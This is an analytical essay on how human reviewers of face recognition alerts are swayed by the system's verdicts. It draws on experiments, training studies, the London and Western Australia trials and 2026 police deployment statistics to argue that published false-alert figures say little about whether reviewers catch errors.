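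The experiment is relevant to procedures in which one person passes an apparent match to another, as in the Home Office's checks at ports. It is less relevant to criminal records, because a real expert's opinion, unlike a record, is evidence about the faces. Participants also had to remember the face in the video, while the operator of a live system can see both images at once.

Changing the opinion from "no match" to "match" raised the share of "match" answers by about 6 percentage points with the sharper videos and by 9 or 10 points with the blurrier ones. This fits the prediction that people might rely more on an opinion when the video is poor, but the difference by video quality was not statistically significant.

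Curley and colleagues also gave all participants a standard test of memory for faces and concluded that better ability did not protect people from bias. Their evidence is weak. Only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, and test scores did not predict overall accuracy in the experiment. If the test did not identify the people who were good at the task, it could not show whether they were harder to influence. The researchers also mainly tested whether ability predicted accuracy, not whether the opinions had less effect on more able people.

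*Verifying unfamiliar identities* describes experiments in which people were more likely to say that two photographs showed the same person when one of them was set in a passport. Overall accuracy is similar with and without the document, according to *Understanding the document bias in face matching*, so the passport seems to make people readier to see a match without changing how well they tell faces apart. The plain background and fixed pose of a custody photograph might also affect reviewers' judgments, even if the screen does not mention an offence.

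### Which information bears on the comparison

A reviewer does need some background information. If the watchlist photograph is ten years old, a difference in hairline means less than it would if the photograph were from last month. Forensic scientists call such information task-relevant. They should rely only on task-relevant information when they analyse evidence, according to the National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*.

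Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, give the commission's test in mathematical form. Let H be the hypothesis that the two images show the same person, E the similarities and differences that the reviewer sees, and I the extra information. The information is task-relevant if

P(E | H, I) ≠ P(E | H) or P(E | not H, I) ≠ P(E | not H)

The first part is whether the information changes how likely these similarities and differences are if the images show the same person. The age of the photograph passes this part, because a person's face changes over ten years. The second part is whether the information changes how likely they are if the images show two different people. News that the candidate has an identical twin passes this part, because a different person could then look almost exactly like him.

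The type of offence, such as robbery or fraud, does not affect how closely a wanted man resembles his own photograph or how likely a stranger is to resemble him.

| Information on the screen | Relevant to comparing the faces? | Other use |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the watchlist photograph | Yes | None |
| Lighting and camera angle | Yes | None |
| Candidate has an identical twin | Yes | Suggests whom else to check |
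| Wanted for armed robbery | No | Helps officers decide how to approach |
| Lives near the camera | No | Makes it likelier that he would pass by |
| In prison today | No | Rules him out, if the record is right |

The last two rows show that task-irrelevant information can still be important. If the candidate is in prison, the person in the street must be somebody else, however alike they look. In Bayes' rule, that fact belongs in the prior odds, and the face comparison supplies the likelihood ratio. An officer needs both before stopping anyone, but the reviewer should not let the prior odds change the likelihood ratio.

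A watchlist entry may mix information that is relevant to comparing faces with information that is not. For example, it might list a man's offence, which is irrelevant, and also note that he recently shaved his head, which is relevant because it explains a difference in hair.

Gebharter and Sikorski argue that the test permits some information that a court could still count twice, and they propose versions that also consider what causes what. Suppose the man shaved his head the day after a robbery. The reviewer needs to know this, but a detective may also treat it as a sign of guilt.

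### Would context make the reviewer more accurate?

Some forensic scientists object that an examiner who ignores useful information will make more mistakes. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), a post on a blog about forensic science and the law, notes that statisticians sometimes prefer a biased method of estimation because its answers tend to be closer to the truth. In the same way, an examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed might be right more often, since people who confess are usually guilty.

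The usual reply is that the information then counts twice. Gebharter and Sikorski illustrate this with a fingerprint examiner who narrowly favours a match but hears that a DNA test on the same weapon found no match. DNA is generally more reliable, so the examiner is more likely to be right by reporting "no match". The court then hears two results that agree and may acquit. If the suspect is guilty, the court doesn't learn of the disagreement that might have led it to ask for more tests. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox, because an examiner can become more accurate while making the court's decision worse.

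The objection is partly valid for searches of stored photographs. In a robbery investigation, a candidate who has committed similar robberies is more likely to be the robber, but the detective can consider that after the comparison.

This argument has less force for a live alert. The operator must decide whether the passer-by is the person on the watchlist, and a passer-by is no more likely to be a particular robber than a particular fraudster just because robbery is more violent. Knowing the offence would therefore do little to improve the operator's accuracy, even if nobody later counted that information twice.

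The offence can still be a good reason to act on weaker evidence, because failing to stop a murderer is worse than failing to stop a shoplifter. Take Anna, the invented reviewer who normally accepts 80% of match pairs and 20% of mismatch pairs. Suppose that true and false alerts are equally common, and that missing a dangerous man is three times as bad as stopping an innocent one. Her best criterion is then

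c = −ln(3) / 1.7 ≈ −0.65

With this criterion, she would accept about 93% of true alerts and 42% of false ones. Officers would stop twice as many innocent people who resemble dangerous suspects, and would approach them expecting violence. The likelihood ratio of her confirmation would fall from 4 to about 2.2, but the log would record only a confirmed match in either case.

A police force might accept that trade-off for a few very serious offences, but it should treat this as a decision about risk, not a finding that the faces look more alike.

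Operators may sincerely believe that the offence did not affect their judgement and still be wrong. Thompson describes a consumer study in which people compared four pairs of socks and tended to prefer whichever pair was on the far right. When asked whether position had influenced them, the participants denied it and praised the quality of the socks.

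## Ability, trust and training of reviewers

A police force can choose better reviewers or train the ones it has. Either might make reviewers more accurate, but not necessarily more independent of the system. Carla, the most skilled of the three invented reviewers, accepts 10% of mismatch pairs when she leans towards neither answer. If a "match" verdict from the system made her lean as far as Ben does, she would accept about 20%.

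The expert's skill would still be useful, because Anna accepts 20% even without leaning towards the system's answer. An expert who leans towards that answer may be no worse for a wrongly flagged person than an ordinary reviewer who ignores it. To know how reliable a confirmation is, a police force has to measure both how well its reviewers tell faces apart and how much the system's answer influences them.

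### Who is more accurate

White and colleagues tested Australian passport staff on the kind of candidate list they check at work. Each list showed an applicant and eight candidates that face recognition software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. Half the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant. The study compared 48 untrained people with 24 reviewers, who check such lists as one of many duties and have had little training, and 7 facial examiners, specialists who analyse suspected fraud in detail. Everyone had 18 seconds per list.

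The passport staff who used the software checked about 60 lists a day on average, yet the reviewers got only 48% of the test lists right, the same as the untrained people. The examiners got 69% right. They missed the right person about as often as the others did but picked a wrong person less often. Their advantage was therefore in rejecting lookalikes, which a reviewer has to do when an alert is false.

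*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) describes the same test with seven super-recognisers, who got 76% right. With so few people, the gap between them and the examiners could easily be due to chance.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested people on 20 very hard pairs of faces. They judged one pair at a time, as in a live alert, but had far more time. The students judged the pairs in one session, while everyone else had three months and could use their own tools. Accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, as in the later study that averaged human and machine ratings.

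| Group | People tested | Median accuracy | Share who beat 95% of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – |

The differences among the first three groups were not statistically significant, but individuals varied greatly. Each of those three groups included at least one person who did worse than the median student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. Job title is therefore a poor guide to a person's ability, and a police force would learn more by testing each reviewer, as White and colleagues recommend.

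Neither test reproduces the conditions in a police van, where an operator has a few seconds to judge an alert. White and colleagues note that examiners' advantage is clearest when they have more time and good images, and operators reviewing live alerts often have neither.

Phillips and colleagues also tested four algorithms dating from 2015 to 2017, which scored between 0.68 and 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores gave a median accuracy of 1.0, better than averaging two examiners' ratings. This suggests the examiners and the algorithm made different mistakes. But the examiners rated the faces without seeing the algorithm's scores, so the study did not test whether seeing them would have changed the examiners' ratings.

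### Professionals who see wrong advice

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, Ng (2024) tested how professionals respond to a system's verdict. The participants were 28 members of a professional association for face matching, most of them facial examiners, and 28 novices of similar age and gender. For each of 40 pairs of faces, they judged whether the faces matched, saw a label reading "same" or "different", rated how much they trusted the label, and answered again. Ng told them the labels came from an AI system of unknown reliability. Half of the labels were wrong.

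Ng reports sensitivity separately for correctly and wrongly labelled pairs. It fell from 2.93 to 1.21 for professionals and from 2.23 to 0.99 for novices. These figures do not mean that a wrong label made people worse at seeing faces. When every label is correct, all the match pairs carry the label "same" and all the mismatch pairs the label "different", so anyone who leans towards the label will seem more skilled. When every label is wrong, the same leaning makes them seem less skilled. The two effects can be separated:

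average sensitivity = (d′ with correct labels + d′ with wrong labels) / 2

shift in criterion = (d′ with correct labels − d′ with wrong labels) / 2

The shift is the difference between the resemblance a person demands when the label is "different" and when it is "same".

| | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct labels | 95% | 88% |
| Accuracy with wrong labels | 72% | 68% |
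| Average sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Shift in criterion | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Trust in correct labels, out of 100 | 55 | 72 |
| Trust in wrong labels, out of 100 | 35 | 52 |

The professionals were better than the novices at telling faces apart, but the labels moved their criterion at least as far as the novices'. The labels may have moved it further, but this is uncertain because the professionals' results varied widely and each person saw only 20 wrong labels. The professionals were significantly more accurate than the novices when the label was correct (p = 0.002) but not when it was wrong (p = 0.20).

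Some of the results favour the professionals, who trusted the labels less and changed their first answer less often. But they changed to a wrong answer almost as often as the novices did, on about 9% of mismatch pairs and 15% of match pairs. Low stated trust evidently did little to prevent these errors. People may give a label a low trust rating because it contradicts what they have just decided, then follow it anyway when the faces are hard to judge.

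As with the Maryland experiments, the labels were wrong so often that the effects may differ in size for real alerts. The professionals were also a mixed group of 17 examiners, 3 reviewers, 2 police investigators and 6 people who described their occupation as "other". Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that expertise in faces makes a person's judgement independent.

Research on other police work offers less direct evidence. In *The Forensic Confirmation Bias* (van den Eeden, de Poot and van Koppen, 2019), 58 crime scene investigators and 36 students examined a mock scene that could have been a suicide or a killing. Some had heard beforehand that it was a suicide, some that it was a violent death, and some nothing. This information affected their first impression and how many traces they decided to secure. People who expected a murder secured the most. The researchers found no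 sign that the investigators did better than the students, who were more confident in their first impression and secured more of the traces related to the crime.

In an earlier study by the same group, prior information helped experienced investigators when it was correct and misled them when it was wrong. A review, *Decision-making at the crime scene*, describes a newer experiment with English, Norwegian and Swedish investigators and English members of the public. Information about the death significantly changed the public's judgement. The investigators' judgement moved in the same direction, but not significantly. This might mean experience gives some protection, but an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups hardly differ. Searching a room is also a very different task from comparing two faces.

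### Why trust helps and harms

Suppose a reviewer is right on a share h of pairs when working alone, and the system is right on a share s. If the reviewer follows the system on a share t of pairs, chosen without regard to how hard they are, the expected accuracy is

h + t(s − h)

If the system is more accurate than the reviewer, every increase in trust raises overall accuracy. But on the pairs that the system gets wrong, the reviewer's accuracy is only

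(1 − t)h

which falls to zero when the reviewer always follows the system. The same trust that makes the reviewer right more often leaves the system's mistakes uncorrected.

In an online experiment by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 160 Americans judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with verdicts from a system that they knew to be right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy was 82% alone and 91% with the verdicts. Before seeing the verdicts, 130 people had said that they trusted the system to help them and 30 that they didn't. The median gain was 10 percentage points for the first group and about 6 for the second. People also tended to gain more if they trusted the system more than they trusted themselves.

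The system was wrong about two of the 40 pairs. People who trusted it got 78% of such pairs right when they saw no verdict, but 53% when they saw the wrong one. Among those who did not trust it, accuracy fell from 79% to 67%. The difference between the groups when they saw wrong verdicts was barely significant (p = 0.044). The comparison is based on a small number of answers, and the researchers had not planned it.

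Fifteen people scored 100% with the system's help, correcting both of its mistakes and accepting all its correct verdicts. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock suggest that employers might look for such people, who seemed to combine skill with trust. But without help, these 15 were about as accurate (86%) as the people who went on to score 95% or 97.5%, so skill does not set them apart from the next best. With only two mistakes to catch, some of them may have been lucky. Three other people scored 100% without help, but all three made mistakes with it.

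Automation researchers often recommend calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as its accuracy justifies. This helps a reviewer be right as often as possible, but it does not produce independent review. If nothing else distinguished the image pairs, a reviewer who is right 82% of the time and knows that the system is right 95% of the time would do best by always agreeing with it, and the reviewer's confirmation would then add no evidence.

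Trust that varied from pair to pair would be more useful, because the reviewer could accept clear matches and examine doubtful ones. In another experiment, Ng tried to encourage this by showing, next to the system's label, a number for how different the system rated the two faces. The number changed neither people's decisions nor their trust in the labels. Ng thought the brief instructions on how to read it might not have been enough.

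### Experience without feedback

The passport reviewers in White's study had been in the job for between two months and 26 years, and those with longer service were no more accurate. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) found that security professionals with experience of checking identity cards were as likely as other people to miss mismatches when these were rare.

The likely reason is that officers seldom find out about their mistakes. An officer who accepts an impostor's passport may never hear of it. Without knowing which decisions were wrong, the officer cannot learn which differences between faces matter.

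Operators of live systems get more feedback, but mostly about the alerts they confirm. In the earlier example, where 90 of 100 alerts are true, the reviewer who judges only the faces is wrong about 1 in 40 of the alerts they confirm, and the one who follows the system 60% of the time is wrong about 1 in 14. Both would think they were good at the job. Neither will find out that the first also let 13 or 14 wanted people go, and the second about 5.

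Feedback can even teach reviewers to depend on the system. Fysh and Bindemann's students often followed wrong labels after feedback had shown them that earlier labels were right. An operator who works for months with an accurate system has much the same experience.

Reviewers could get better feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise* recommends practice with both fraudulent documents and fraudulent identities, with feedback on each. White and colleagues suggest putting known matches into the lists that staff check at work. For live alerts, a supervisor could mix stored alerts with lookalike pairs whose identities are known, have the operator judge them after a shift, and then go through the answers with the operator.

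### What professional courses achieve

Most employers rely on training courses. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eleven courses for police, passport and border staff in several countries. All eleven taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Fewer than half mentioned that identifying unfamiliar faces is difficult, and only two gave any error rates.

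The researchers then tested four of the courses by comparing trainees' accuracy before and after the course with that of people who had taken other training. Sixty students took one of two online courses that lasted an hour. Another 204 people, staff of an Australian government agency who had compared faces at work for an average of seven years, took a half-day course with an instructor. None of these courses improved accuracy on any of the three tests each group took.

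Yet 93% of the people on the half-day course believed they had improved, compared with 31% of a control group that had taken a course on resolving conflicts. Trainees' opinions are therefore no evidence that a course works. A course that raised confidence but not skill could also lead reviewers to overrule the system more often without getting better at choosing when to do so, because people in Ng's experiment were more likely to keep their first answer when they felt confident about it.

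A three-day course for British police officers and staff improved its 32 trainees' scores on a standard test with good photographs and on another test that included upside-down faces. It did not improve their scores on the test that most resembled both their work and a live alert, which paired images such as custody photographs with poorer ones such as stills from street cameras. After the course, the trainees got 72% of those pairs right and the control group got 71%.

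Facial examiners have more rigorous training than this, followed by long practice under senior colleagues who tell them when they are wrong. Towler and colleagues think that this mentoring may explain examiners' accuracy, but people with a talent for faces may also be more likely to become examiners and to stay in the job. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow recruits from their first day rather than compare examiners with other people at a single point in time.

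### How many users have had training

According to *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, seven law enforcement agencies began using commercial or non-profit face recognition services without requiring any training in face recognition. Six of them had figures for October 2019 to March 2022. They ran about 63,000 searches in that period, about 60,000 of them before the agency required training. Investigators at these agencies search stored photographs and do not review live alerts.

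At the FBI, 196 people had used Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of photographs from the web, but only 10 of them had completed the bureau's training. The FBI's ethics council had approved one unit's use of the service partly because the paperwork described the training as required, when the FBI only recommended it.

Homeland Security Investigations, part of the US immigration service, made a training course compulsory in March 2021, but GAO found that 15 of its 106 users ran searches before completing it over the next year or so. They accounted for 569 of 2,689 searches (21%). The Marshals Service instead cut the number of people with access from 103 to 3, all of whom had taken the course.

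The rules have since become stricter. The FBI has required training since December 2023, and Homeland Security Investigations has checked its users' training every year since 2024. GAO's follow-up, which runs to January 2026, records these changes but gives no new count of trained users.

Staff who have all been trained may also not be good at the task. The courses at Homeland Security Investigations lasted about three and a half hours and one hour, and covered useful topics such as privacy, poor-quality images and how to submit a photograph. The Marshals' course came from Clearview AI itself and lasted about four hours. Courses of similar length did not improve accuracy in Towler's tests. The FBI's 24-hour course is closer to the three-day one that had some effect. The FBI's new policy requires training to follow the guidelines of the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a body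 of government agencies. Towler and colleagues point out that these guidelines cite no research showing that the training they recommend works, and that short courses that complied with them did not improve accuracy.

### What a course would have to show

None of the tests in Towler's study included a system's verdict, so even a course that raised scores would have been shown only to improve accuracy. To find out whether a course helps reviewers judge independently of the verdict, researchers would have to test them on the same kinds of face pairs with and without the verdict "match", before and after the training.

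The next table gives invented results for a group of reviewers who start with the same skill as Anna and Ben. The first figure in each cell is the share of pairs they accept when they see no verdict, and the second is the share they accept when they see "match".

| Reviewers | Match pairs accepted | Mismatch pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 80% / 90% | 20% / 34% |
| After a course that improves skill only | 90% / 96% | 10% / 20% |
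| After a course that removes the influence only | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% |
| After a course that teaches distrust | 80% / 71% | 20% / 13% |

An ordinary accuracy test, with no verdicts shown, would miss the benefit of the course that removes the verdict's influence, because reviewers do no better on such a test after the course than before. Counting only the false alerts that reviewers accept would not distinguish that course from the one that improves skill, since both bring the figure down to 20%. The course that teaches distrust would score best on that count, even though its reviewers still respond to the verdict, by tending to decide against it, and let more wanted people go.

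A training course protects reviewers' independence if the two figures in each cell come closer together and sensitivity does not fall. The reviewers will then confirm fewer true alerts than before, because they based some of their earlier confirmations on the system's verdict rather than on the faces. A police force that judged the course by the number of wanted people caught would therefore probably call it a failure.

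The test should use mismatched pairs that a real system has picked out as lookalikes, and reviewers should have only the few seconds they would get at work. The system's verdicts should rarely be wrong, or reviewers will become more suspicious than they would be in the job. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 34% to 20% in the share of false alerts that reviewers accept, researchers would need about 160 answers from trained reviewers and 160 from a control group. If each person saw only two wrong "match" verdicts, that would take at least 80 people in each group.

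The control group should get a short warning that the system makes mistakes, because Barragan and colleagues found signs that even stating an algorithm's accuracy beside each pair reduces the algorithm's influence. A three-day course should achieve more than a line of text on the screen.

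## Observations of live alert systems in use

Police forces seldom test their operators in this way. Most evidence about reviewers at work comes from researchers who watched them handle real alerts and from figures the forces publish. Measuring what a reviewer contributes requires records of both the false alerts the reviewer rejected and the false alerts that led to a stop, and few records include both.

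### Forty-two alerts in London

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) gives the most detailed account of what happens after an alert. At six trials, Fussey and Murray watched officers in the control room, usually a van, decide whether each match was credible. Officers had the chance to act on 42 alerts.

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
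| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the candidate | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the candidate | 8 |

The officers had instructions to accept a match if it was more likely than not to be right. By that standard, more than half of the people they stopped should have been correctly matched, but only 8 of 22 (36%) were. Fussey and Murray called the officers' judgement of the matches "extremely unreliable".

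That may be a little harsh. Officers checked identities by stopping people, so some may have deliberately used a loose criterion, accepting doubtful matches because they could check the person's identity during the stop.

### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray saw a tendency to stop the person unless something prevented it, which they called a "presumption to intervene". Officers in the control room sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while still discussing the match. Each time, officers tried to stop the person, even when the control room later rejected the match. At the last trial, in Romford, the officers in the van adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed among themselves.

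Some officers on the street at Romford had handheld devices that received each alert at the same time as the operators in the van. The police had intended the devices as a second check, but the officers carrying them never rejected the operators' decisions to stop someone and often overruled their decisions not to. The devices also listed matches that scored below the threshold of 0.55, with the highest score at the top.

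Adding a second reviewer who can order a stop but not prevent one increases false confirmations. When two of the hypothetical careful reviewers had to agree and their mistakes were unrelated, they confirmed only 4% of false alerts. If either could order a stop alone, they would confirm 36% of false alerts and 98% of true ones, and the likelihood ratio would fall from about 18 to 2.7.

On at least five occasions at Romford, officers with handheld devices made the decisive choice to stop someone, and three of the people stopped were not the person the system had matched them to. One was a 14-year-old in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists to a side street, and the control room rejected the match only after they had stopped him.

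Officers who acted quickly on an alert were occasionally right. In Soho, two officers were looking at the same alert when one left the van to find the man. The other decided that the match was probably wrong because the faces seemed to differ in age, but the first officer had already stopped the man, and the match was correct.

Trust in the system may have contributed to the presumption. Officers heard at every briefing that an alert alone did not establish identity, but one briefing described the technology as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Time pressure and equipment failures contributed too. When the radio and tablets failed in Soho, an officer chased a man on foot after a very quick decision. A later review of the images found important differences between the two faces.

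The officers became more sceptical of the alerts. They accepted the first seven they could act on, six of which were wrong, and did not reject one until midway through the third trial. From then on they rejected 16 of 35 alerts, and 7 of the 15 people they stopped had been correctly identified. This fits the idea that operators learn from a run of false alerts, although the locations and watchlists also changed.

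### How much the officers added

If the four people who disappeared are left out, the likelihood ratio of the officers' confirmations was at most about 2.1. This upper limit assumes that all 16 rejected alerts were false, which would mean officers confirmed all 8 true alerts and 14 of 30 false ones. Nobody can calculate the exact ratio, because the officers never learned who the people in the rejected alerts were.

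Some of the rejected alerts may have been true. Street officers using handheld devices stopped four people whose matches were rejected in the van, either before or after the stop, and one of the four was the candidate. If a quarter of all 16 rejected alerts were true, officers confirmed 8 of 12 true alerts and 14 of 26 false ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Four cases are far too few to establish that rate, but the ratio depends heavily on how many of the unchecked alerts were true.

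Fussey and Murray list the similarity scores for the 37 alerts in Soho and Romford that officers could act on. The scores separated correct alerts from incorrect ones better than the officers did.

| Similarity score | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 30 | 15 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.61 or more | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

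A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine mistaken stops at these four trials, along with two of the eight correct ones. The officers accepted half of the low-scoring alerts, and most of the people they then stopped had been misidentified.

### How an alert shapes suspicion

An alert can influence more than an officer's comparison of two faces. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes a 2021 paper by the sociologists Pete Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes. They argue that an officer who recognises someone in the street forms the suspicion personally, whereas an officer who receives an alert interprets a suggestion from elsewhere. In their view, the technology has "a framing and priming role in how suspicion is generated".

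Police in England and Wales may ask anyone a question, but they need reasonable suspicion to detain a person who does not want to answer. In September 2025, Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued that an alert cannot supply that suspicion by itself, because it may be wrong. If they are right, the reviewer's own judgment matters a great deal, because a confirmation that merely repeats the alert gives an officer no more reason for suspicion than the alert did.

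The case of Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, suggests that an alert can keep influencing officers after they have compared the person with the watchlist image. The Metropolitan Police's system wrongly matched him to someone on the watchlist. According to Computer Weekly, he showed officers several identity documents. These were much better evidence of his identity than the alert, but the officers reportedly still held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest.

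One case cannot show how often this happens, and the sociologists observed officers without comparing those who had received an alert with those who had not. They do, however, identify a second point at which judgement can fail. The officer in the street is the last check on a false alert, and already knows that the system has flagged a match and that a colleague has usually agreed.

### When the operator's answer counts as the truth

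The Cardiff University evaluation of South Wales Police counted the alerts that operators rejected. But Fussey and Murray explain that the evaluators defined a false positive as a match the operators judged to be wrong, and a true positive as one they judged to be right. The operators' judgments could therefore never be counted as mistaken, and if they had confirmed every alert, the system would have appeared to produce no false positives.

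Under this definition, 16 of the 42 alerts in the London trials were false and the other 26 were true, but identity checks showed that at least 14 of those 26 were wrong. The Cardiff figures can show how often operators disagreed with the system, but not whether they were right to disagree.

Current British definitions are better. The College of Policing's *Terminology* calls an alert a "false alert" if the operator rejects it without anyone approaching the person, and a "confirmed false alert" if officers discover the error after approaching the person. If a force published counts of both, readers could calculate what share of the known false alerts its operators had caught.

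True alerts are less clear-cut, because a force may log an alert as true without checking the person's identity. Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus* reports that the Metropolitan Police recorded all four alerts at one deployment as true, although officers spoke to only three of the people. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, says its observers have seen the same thing at other deployments.

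### London in 2026

According to the South East Londoner, the share of the London system's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment, all with a threshold of 0.64. Between 6 January and 7 September, the cameras scanned about 4.07 million faces and raised 2,435 alerts, of which the force recorded 13 as false. If that record is right, about 99.5% of the alerts were true.

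The record lists confirmed and unconfirmed false alerts in separate columns, and all 13 false alerts are in the confirmed column. If the force uses these terms as the College of Policing does, its operators rejected no false alerts in eight months, and every false alert that anyone noticed was discovered after an officer had approached the person.

It is surprising that the operators rejected none of the 13 false alerts, even if the people closely resembled the candidates. The invented careful reviewer would have rejected about 10 of the 13 alerts, and Edakoth's volunteers rejected 79% of the hardest lookalikes. Even operators who rejected only one false alert in five on average would have had only a 5 or 6% chance of rejecting none of 13.

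The operators may have rejected some alerts that the force recorded in another category, possibly "no action", though that column also seems to cover people whom officers stopped and let go. BBC News reported that in the previous year, between September 2024 and September 2025, the system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers spoke to six of them and did not stop the other four. Operators may have rejected those four matches, or officers may have lost sight of the people.

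If operators really do confirm nearly everything, they need not be careless. The record contains about 186 true alerts for each false one. Anna, the invented reviewer, would make the most correct decisions at that ratio with a criterion of

c = ln(1/186) / 1.7 ≈ −3.1

She would then accept almost every true alert and about 99% of the false ones. This is an extreme case of the low-prevalence effect, which can occur even when a reviewer does not defer to the software.

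There may have been more than 13 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police recorded another 38 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If these were wrong as rarely as the other alerts, we would expect none of them to be false. But they may have been wrong more often, since officers may have decided not to stop some people because they doubted the alert.

Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 42 alerts from six deployments in December 2025 and January 2026. The force recorded none of them as false. The system may be very accurate, but these figures cannot show whether an operator would have noticed a mistake.

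*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, audited five police forces and found better compliance for live systems than for searches of stored images. The regulator still wanted better senior oversight, staff training and accuracy checks. It also asked for clearer records of what personal information forces use and share, which a force could provide without recording how often its operators disagree with the system.

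### The trial in Western Australia

The Western Australia Police Force modelled its trial on London's. Under the force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), trained officers had to review each alert before approaching anyone. In its guidance, the force tells them to consider how similar the images are, the similarity score, and conditions such as the environment. They therefore had the score as well as the alert, much as Kokje's participants had a score beside a verdict.

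The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports on 100 deployments between June and October 2026. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, and police made 122 arrests. Nine alerts were incorrect. The force expresses this as 0.00065% of the faces scanned, but it is 3.1% of the alerts, about six times the share in London.

Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reports two incorrect alerts among the first week's 33, which leaves seven among the remaining 259. The share of incorrect alerts was higher in the first week, but with so few errors the difference could easily be chance, so it does not show that the officers or the settings improved.

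CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports in *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) that the police commissioner, Col Blanch, said officers had spoken to all nine people and arrested none of them. The conversations in the street evidently worked as a safeguard against arrest, but officers had approached all nine falsely flagged people despite the review of the images.

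The force may have left out of its total other false alerts that reviewers rejected. But if the nine in its total were the only ones, London and Western Australia together had 22 false alerts and no recorded rejections. If reviewers caught one false alert in five, that result would occur less than 1% of the time. Either reviewers in both forces approve nearly every alert, or the published figures leave out the false alerts that reviewers rejected.

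### Alerts in shops

Shops use the same kind of alert, but fewer figures are published about its use there. Facewatch supplies face recognition to more than 125 British retailers and sent them nearly 300,000 alerts in the first half of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* (2026). The article gives an accuracy of 99.98% for the company's system, which combines two algorithms with human review.

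If the 99.98% figure is the share of alerts that were right, about 60 of the 300,000 were wrong. If it is the share of all faces or comparisons judged correctly, the number of wrong alerts could be far higher. Either way, the figure covers the software and the reviewer together. Only a count of rejected alerts would show whether the reviewer caught thousands of errors or none.

Reviewers may have little time to judge an alert. Facewatch's chief executive says the system delivers alerts within four seconds, compared with an average of nine seconds in January. If a person compares the faces during that time, they have about as long as participants had in the shorter conditions of Hua's experiment on time pressure.

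Shops are also less likely than police to discover their mistakes. A police officer can check a document or a fingerprint, but a customer whom shop staff turn away may leave without proving who they are. The shop could then count the alert as correct because nobody showed it was wrong.

In a supermarket trial in New Zealand, two trained members of staff had to agree on a match, so either could prevent action, the opposite of the arrangement at Romford. The value of their agreement depends on whether they judged the faces separately. To assess that, a shop would have to record both people's answers, including when they disagreed.

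### Why a low false alert rate says little about the reviewer

Police forces usually calculate the false alert rate as the College of Policing defines it, by dividing false alerts by the number of faces that passed the camera. At Cricklewood on 3 August 2026, one of six alerts (about 17%) was false. The Metropolitan Police recorded a false alert rate of 0.028% because about 3,500 faces had passed.

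The rate of false alerts per face scanned is a poor guide to how many of the alerts a reviewer sees are false. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones. The Metropolitan Police had almost the same rate, one false alert for roughly every 313,000 faces, but nearly all of its alerts were correct.

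Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the station trial continued beyond 500,000 faces with still only one false match, but that no arrests resulted directly from it. A separate pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon also raised one false alert, among more than 470,000 people who walked past. Officers spoke to that person and let them go, according to Sky News' *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*. The reviewer therefore did not catch the pilot's only false alert before officers approached the person.

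Dividing by alerts gives a more informative rate, but that rate still mainly reflects the software, the threshold and the crowd. The next table shows how two invented reviewers would judge 2,422 true alerts and 13 false ones, roughly the numbers in London.

| Reviewer | True alerts rejected | False alerts confirmed | Correct decisions | Alerts the log would call false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 13 | 99.5% | 13 |
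| Judges the faces alone | 363 | 2.6 | 85.0% | 376 |

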